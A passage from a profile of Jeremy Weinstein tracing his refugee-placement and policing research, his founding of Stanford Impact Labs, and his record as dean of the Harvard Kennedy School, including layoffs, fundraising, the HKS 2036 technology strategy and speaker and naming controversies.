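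Weinstein is listed second among the paper's 26 authors, between Graeme Blair of UCLA and Fotini Christia of MIT. He also co-edited the project's book, *Crime, Insecurity, and Community Policing*, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Both suggest he helped lead the joint project.

### Where should refugees live?

In 2016, after dealing with the Syrian refugee crisis in government, Weinstein became a faculty co-director of the Immigration Policy Lab, a Stanford group that designs and tests migration policies with governments and charities. He also directed the university's Global Studies Division. The lab credits him with extending its research beyond the United States and Europe, including work on legal labour migration in West Africa and a dataset of policies on forced displacement in 193 countries. He was a principal investigator on studies of what leads Syrian refugees in Lebanon to return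 home and how Jordanians view refugees.

The lab's best-known project is GeoMatch, an algorithm that recommends where to settle refugees. It learns from records of earlier arrivals, which show their age, education and language, where officials sent them and whether they found work. A separate model for each location then estimates a new arrival's chance of getting a job there, because a skill that helps in one town may be useless in another. The algorithm combines the estimates for each family, whose members have to stay together, and looks for the placements that give the best overall result without exceeding any town's capacity.

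Suppose two refugees are arriving and two towns have one place each. The chances of finding a job in this example are invented:

| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee A | 60 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Refugee B | 55 per cent | 20 per cent |

Both would do better in Northtown, and A has the better chance of a job there. But sending A to Northtown and B to Southtown would produce 0.8 jobs on average (0.60 + 0.20), while the opposite arrangement would produce 1.05 (0.50 + 0.55). The algorithm therefore sends B to Northtown and A to Southtown, which lowers A's chance of a job by ten percentage points and raises B's by 35.

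Kirk Bansak, Jeremy Ferwerda, Jens Hainmueller, Andrea Dillon, Dominik Hangartner, Duncan Lawrence and Weinstein published the method in *Science* in 2018. They calculated that it would have raised employment from about 34 to 48 per cent among a group of refugees in the United States, and from about 15 to 26 per cent among a group in Switzerland.

Those gains come from a simulation in which the researchers used a model to predict how people would have fared in towns where they had never lived. They also assumed that a town could take more workers of the same kind without making it harder for each of them to find a job. By 2024 agencies in both countries were using the algorithm, according to the Immigration Policy Lab. That shows that the agencies found it practical, but not that refugees it places find work more often than similar refugees whom officials place in the usual way.

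Weinstein contributed to GeoMatch early on by connecting the lab to resettlement agencies through a workshop that produced the idea and the partnerships. He had played a similar role in the Open Government Partnership.

### Stanford Impact Labs

Weinstein thought universities made this kind of collaboration too hard. He told the Harvard Gazette that walls between academic disciplines, and between researchers and practitioners, get in the way of solving problems. Engineering and medicine have a research and development system that takes an idea from the laboratory through repeated tests before many people use it. Social scientists more often publish a finding and leave it to others to act on it. Police forces around the world, for example, adopted community policing long before anyone had tested the full package across poorer countries.

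He created Stanford Impact Labs (SIL) to give the social sciences a similar system. SIL funds its teams in stages, so that a partnership can develop an idea before seeking money to test or spread it. Its stated goal is to produce new policies, programmes and other interventions, which is more than most research grants require.

SIL also tries to change what professors do. Its fellowships help faculty who want their work to have an effect outside the university. Its public service sabbaticals place faculty in governments and non-profits, where they can learn which problems they might help with. Weinstein had effectively taken two such sabbaticals.

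The accounts from Stanford and Harvard describe SIL's goals but not how many of its teams have improved people's lives. Weinstein's own field experiments are better evidence of whether the model is likely to work, and they support some of the objections to it.

One objection is that researchers come to depend on their partners. A partner controls access and often the data, can lose interest halfway through, and may not welcome bad news. All the police forces in the six-country project were committed at the start, but several later lost interest. The Liberian experiment could not have happened without the International Rescue Committee's consent to a lottery.

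Weinstein and his colleagues can point to good evidence that they report bad news. The policing teams announced their plans in advance, then published a result that embarrassed everyone involved, including their partners. At IPL, Weinstein started a project to encourage researchers to report studies that find no effect, which journals often neglect.

These safeguards protect only a study's findings, but partners also influence which questions researchers ask. Blair and colleagues concluded that police forces may need structural reform before community policing can work. A police chief who is happy to try town meetings may be much less willing to let researchers experiment with how the force promotes, pays and disciplines officers.

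Another objection is that local successes are hard to repeat. The Liberian programme changed behaviour only in mixed groups, and the one in Sierra Leone had no lasting effect on how communities made decisions. Green takes the Liberian result as a warning against using the same project everywhere, and Fearon advised aid groups to begin with some anthropology. Running the same trial in several countries, as the policing teams did, is a stronger answer because it can show whether an idea works in more than one place before donors spread it, but it is slow and needs many partners at once. So far Weinstein's largest attempt has shown that a popular policy didn't work, which could save governments money but doesn't give them an alternative.

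## Why did Harvard choose him, and what has he done as dean?

Douglas Elmendorf, the economist who had led HKS since January 2016, announced in September 2023 that he would step down the next summer. Alan Garber, then Harvard's interim president, chose Weinstein after a seven-month search and announced the appointment in April 2024.

### The search

Garber preferred an outsider to two senior people at the school. Mao and Patel report in *Harvard President Garber Offered HKS Deanship To Stanford Political Scientist Jeremy Weinstein*, citing a person familiar with the search, that the internal finalists were Archon Fung, director of the school's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation, and David Deming, its academic dean. Some students and faculty had wanted Harvard to stop choosing white men and economists for the job. Weinstein is a white man, but he is a political scientist rather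 than an economist.

Garber told the school that Weinstein was an exceptional scholar with high-level policy experience and a record of starting major initiatives, the Harvard Gazette reported. Besides his posts under Obama, Weinstein had been a senior adviser to President Biden's secretary of state from 2021 to 2022. In *‘Fresh Perspective’*, Mao and Patel report that Jason Furman, an economist on the search committee, gave a similar list: academic excellence, experience of public policy, and building academic institutions. Furman said Weinstein had "three out of three". Neither man compared Weinstein with Fung or Deming, so their remarks only partly explain why Harvard chose him.

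Coming from outside was probably an advantage for Weinstein, because Elmendorf had fallen out with much of his faculty. In 2023 Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, said Elmendorf had blocked him from a fellowship because Roth had criticized Israel. After hundreds of people at Harvard called for Elmendorf to resign, he gave Roth the fellowship and admitted an error. He also angered people by ending the research project of Joan Donovan, a misinformation specialist, who left soon afterwards. Students told Mao and Patel that the new dean's biggest task would be to rebuild trust. Marshall Ganz, a lecturer at the school, thought it was very hard for a struggling institution to reform itself from within.

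### The first year

Weinstein began by visiting each of the nearly 200 faculty members in their office. He also ordered a new faculty lounge, served hors d'oeuvres at faculty meetings and gave professors more time to comment there. More than a dozen of them had only praise for him in *As HKS Dean, Jeremy Weinstein Courts the Faculty* (2025), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. Tarek Masoud, who runs the school's much-debated Middle East dialogues and says he usually tries to "smash idols", did not think Weinstein had "put a foot wrong".

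The faculty's change of mood was probably real and not just politeness toward a dean who controls their budgets, since they had fought Elmendorf in public. But it came early, before Weinstein had laid anyone off.

Students had less praise for him. Weinstein held monthly breakfasts with them and ate in the cafeteria, but several said he was hard to read. Jake Green, a member of the student government, sensed a desire for decisions and asked, "When have you gotten to know enough?" But some international students found him reassuring because they thought he would not give in to the Trump administration.

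In a February 2025 email to the school, Weinstein announced a review to produce a ten-year strategy, and he set up five faculty task forces to work on it. He wrote that changes in Washington had disrupted the school's research and "upended" the careers of alumni in public service, but he avoided criticising Trump directly, according to Cottiss and Spenner in *HKS Dean Weinstein Says Trump Orders Have Disrupted Research, ‘Upended’ Alumni Careers*. He offered coaching to the alumni who had suffered most and announced a fund that would give grants of up to $20,000 each for research on democratic institutions and the changes in government.

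The students' impatience was reasonable, because the review took 18 months and a student who began a two-year master's degree when Weinstein arrived had graduated before he published the plan. A slower process may still have been right for a school whose faculty had just rebelled against its dean, but it did little to help the students enrolled at the time.

### Federal pressure and layoffs

In April 2025 the Trump administration sent Harvard a list of conditions on its federal funding, and Harvard publicly rejected them. The government then terminated nearly all of the university's federal research grants, according to Harvard University's *Financial Overview*. The administration also threatened Harvard's ability to enrol international students, who made up 56 per cent of the Kennedy School's students in 2023.

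Weinstein prepared two fallback plans for those students. One was a new online programme, and the other would have let second-year students finish their degrees at the University of Toronto's Munk School. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard in the News* reported that he stressed HKS would use the plans only if it had to.

In June, Weinstein (2025) told staff that the school would lay some of them off. It had already frozen merit pay, limited hiring, paused non-urgent construction and given up a floor of offices, but he wrote that these savings were not enough. He did not say how many people would lose their jobs or how much the school needed to save.

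Weinstein blamed part of the trouble on research cuts, the threat to international enrolment and a proposed increase in the tax on university endowments. These made an existing problem worse. He had paused faculty hiring in autumn 2024, before Trump returned to office, and had been planning cuts for about six months when he announced the layoffs.

A federal court ruling later led to the return of most of Harvard's grants, though the case was still in litigation when Harvard Magazine published *Harvard’s Endowment, Donations Rise—but the University Runs a Deficit*. The university's federal research revenue still fell nearly 20 per cent in fiscal year 2026, to $506 million, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). That figure covers all of Harvard, and the Kennedy School may have done better or worse.

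In 2026 the pressure extended to military students. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would end graduate-level programmes at Harvard for active-duty service members, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Kennedy School of Government*. In response, HKS let active-duty applicants defer admission or have other schools consider their applications, Harvard Magazine's *University News* reported. By autumn it had also enrolled the first class of its American Service Fellowship, which gives financial aid to veterans and other public servants in mid-career.

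In July 2026 the Justice Department opened an investigation into Harvard's financial aid to Chinese students, suggesting the aid might be discriminatory. Harvard denied discriminating by national origin, according to Harvard Magazine's *New Regulations for International Students, Cambridge Liquor Laws, and Other Harvard Headlines*.

### Did giving really double?

Current-use gifts are donations that Harvard spends in the year they arrive or soon after, instead of investing them in its endowment. They rose from 19 to 36 per cent of the Kennedy School's operating revenue between fiscal years 2025 and 2026, according to Blonigen (2026) in *Harvard Current-Use Gifts Rise 9 Percent to Record $684 Million*. Harvard did not publish the school's dollar totals, so outsiders cannot tell how much giving grew.

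The difficulty is that the share depends on the school's other revenue too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the school took in $100 in 2025, of which $19 came from gifts. Very different years could then produce a share of about 36 per cent:

| | Gifts | Other revenue | Growth in gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $19 | $81 | |
| 2026, if other revenue held steady | $46 | $81 | 142 per cent |
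| 2026, if other revenue fell by about a fifth | $36 | $64 | 89 per cent |
| 2026, if gifts did not grow at all | $19 | $34 | None |

If giving had not increased, the school would have lost more than half of its other revenue in a year, which is hard to believe, so giving very likely rose. But it could have risen by much more or much less than gifts' share of revenue did. Donors could also have raised that share without giving more, by giving money to spend now instead of adding to the endowment.

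Two donors credited the school's leadership and fundraisers in The Harvard Crimson's *HKS Donors Credit Weinstein’s Leadership* (2026). Amjad Bseisu said that Weinstein had built a diverse advisory board that brought in "many more pockets", and Reinhard Gorenflos praised the school's closer ties with its alumni. Both men sit on the Dean's Council, so they were partly praising a group they belong to. Giving to Harvard as a whole also reached a record in 2026, but it grew by only 9 per cent, which doesn't fully explain the Kennedy School's jump. Weinstein's fundraising is a plausible additional explanation.

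### From *System Error* to HKS 2036

Weinstein's plans for technology at HKS go back to his work at Stanford, where he helped teach an undergraduate computer science course called "Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change". He also launched a degree there that combined data science with the social sciences. He developed the course's themes in *System Error* (2021), written with the philosopher Rob Reich and the computer scientist Mehran Sahami.

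Reich, Sahami and Weinstein argue that engineers learn to optimise, picking a measurable goal and pursuing it as efficiently as possible. Engineers cannot find out by optimising whether the goal is good, or how much pursuing it harms privacy, fairness or safety. A social network that maximises the time people spend on it may do so by showing them falsehoods. Investors reward companies for growing before anyone has settled such questions, and legislators have mostly allowed it. Since people reasonably disagree about how to weigh these values, the three think citizens should decide through democratic institutions and not leave the choice to engineers or executives. They want professional standards for software engineers, stronger privacy and competition rules, and more technical expertise in government.

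A serious objection is that this remedy relies on the institutions whose failures Reich, Sahami and Weinstein describe. Legislators who don't understand a technology may write rules that do nothing, or they may depend on lobbyists and write rules that protect the largest companies. The three can reply that governments can hire people who understand the technology, but that takes years, and a company can release a new product to millions of people in a week.

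As dean, Weinstein has tried to supply those people. In spring 2026 he and Sharad Goel, a computer scientist at HKS, taught "Public Problem Solving with Generative AI", which drew on the Stanford course. Many of their students had no technical background, and they learned to write code with AI assistants while discussing how AI might affect security, science, education and healthcare. In one lab, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How AI may change public policy, how we lead*, students built AI simulators to train emergency call takers. The simulators play the part of callers and then assess the trainee's decisions. Call takers often need two years or more of training to judge when to send someone other than armed police, for example to a mental health crisis. The simulators could make this training cheaper, though a city would want to know whether people who trained on them made better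 decisions on real calls.

*System Error* is mostly about how a democracy can restrain technology companies, but as dean, Weinstein talks more about how governments can use technology themselves. He told the Gazette that one of Harvard Kennedy School's most important tasks is to fill public institutions with people who have the technical knowledge to "deliver what people need". His plans still reflect the book's concerns, and the school warns that citizens can't hold anyone accountable for an automated decision if nobody can trace it to a human judgement.

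Those plans are part of HKS 2036, the ten-year strategy Weinstein launched in June 2026. Weinstein, who calls himself the first dean to have studied at the school, set four main aims: to open public service to more people, mainly through financial aid; to help governments work better; to use technology for the public good; and to prepare leaders for polarised times. The second aim involves working with cities, states and national governments on their problems, and resembles his work with Stanford Impact Labs.

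Under the technology aim, HKS intends to train 600 public-sector technologists and 6,000 "technologically informed public leaders" over the decade. It wants them to understand the technology, the systems that govern it, and the ethics and leadership needed to decide its future. The larger target will be much easier to reach if one short course is enough for a leader to qualify.

| | Begun by autumn 2026 | Planned or undecided |
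|---|---|---|
| Teaching | AI courses; a pilot concentration in technology policy | A technology survey course; more technology across the curriculum |
| New degree | A market study | Whether to offer one |
| Faculty | Stephen Casper has joined | Ann-Katrin Reuel is due to join |
| Graduates | The pilot's first students are taking courses | 600 technologists and 6,000 leaders |

The pilot concentration, which opened in September 2026 to students on the master's in public policy, is the most concrete result so far. Applicants need some experience with statistics and programming, which the school's other policy concentrations do not require. They skip the introductory statistics course and start with a harder sequence that includes machine learning. They then take 22 credits of technology courses, including a class on solving public problems with generative AI and a short module on digital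 government, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Kennedy School Pilots Tech Policy Concentration for MPP Students* (2026).

Casper, an AI researcher who came from MIT in the summer to teach AI governance, has spoken most openly about the risks. He said he was watching to see whether HKS would build something "responsibly unambitious or standard" instead of a programme that could keep up with AI. He also saw many encouraging signs, and hoped the school would disprove the view in his field that universities are always a decade late. He has a point about speed, because AI changes quickly and the first students began the concentration more than two years after Weinstein arrived in July 2024.

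Under Weinstein, HKS also hired the consulting firm EY-Parthenon to study demand for possible new programmes, including a degree in technology and public policy. The firm interviewed faculty, students and employers, and Goel said the research helped the school choose what to build first. A school spokesman would not say what the study cost, and at least one professor who had joined the discussions did not recall seeing the findings, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Kennedy School Hired EY-Parthenon to Study Demand for Tech Policy Degree* (2026).

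Goel said the school's decision on a degree would depend partly on how the pilot year goes. The pilot can show whether students want the courses and can cope with them, but it won't be a good guide to whether the courses produce better public servants, because the students who get in already know how to program and might have done well in technology jobs anyway. Weinstein spent years designing experiments to get around this problem. If more qualified students apply than HKS can take, it could do the same by choosing among them by lottery.

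### Kristof's honour and Wexner's name

In September 2026 Weinstein refused to withdraw an invitation to Nicholas Kristof, a New York Times columnist, to give the school's endowed Malcolm H. Wiener Lecture. HKS had invited him in March. In May Kristof published a column about allegations that Israeli guards, soldiers and interrogators sexually abused Palestinian detainees. The Harvard Jewish Alumni Alliance objected to his sourcing and pointed out that the paper's executive editor had said the newsroom would not have run the piece. The paper's opinion editor said her staff had checked the reporting and found no errors. Weinstein replied that withdrawing the invitation "calls into question our very commitment to free speech", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Rejects Jewish Alumni Group’s Call to Revoke Kristof Honor* (2026). The alliance answered that it had never disputed Kristof's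 right to speak, only the school's decision to honour him. Adams (2026) made the same complaint in *HKS Used Free Speech as a Cop-Out*, after Kristof gave the lecture. These critics are right that an honour involves a judgement about merit, and Weinstein ignored the alliance's request to publish the criteria. But HKS had chosen Kristof two months before the column appeared, so taking the honour back would have punished him for writing it and could have made later speakers more cautious. Weinstein also kept his opinion of the column to himself, whereas in 2024 Elmendorf had let a Palestinian professor speak but called her comments on the October 7 attack "abhorrent".

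Weinstein had less say over the Wexner building, which Leslie Wexner, a retail billionaire, had given $35 million to name. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 a group of students, faculty and staff asked Harvard to remove the name, citing Wexner's "strong ties" to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Epstein was Wexner's financial adviser for decades. Wexner denies any part in Epstein's crimes and says he cut ties with him in 2007. Under Harvard University's (2025) procedure, the central administration checks for legal obligations before anyone reviews the merits of such a request, and this one did not pass that check. In June Weinstein told the school that Harvard's legal obligations ruled out the change, and promised to look for ways to "contextualize" Wexner's association with Epstein. Matthew Baum, a professor who helped lead the request, said Harvard never explained what the obligations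 were. In November Weinstein asked a working group of faculty, staff and students, led by the emeritus lecturer Jeffrey Seglin, to collect opinions and bring him options, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Weinstein Forms Harvard Kennedy School Working Group to ‘Contextualize’ Wexner-Epstein Ties* (2026). He also announced an annual lecture on gender-based violence and women's rights, but had not responded to the petitioners' request for a permanent professorship on sexual violence.
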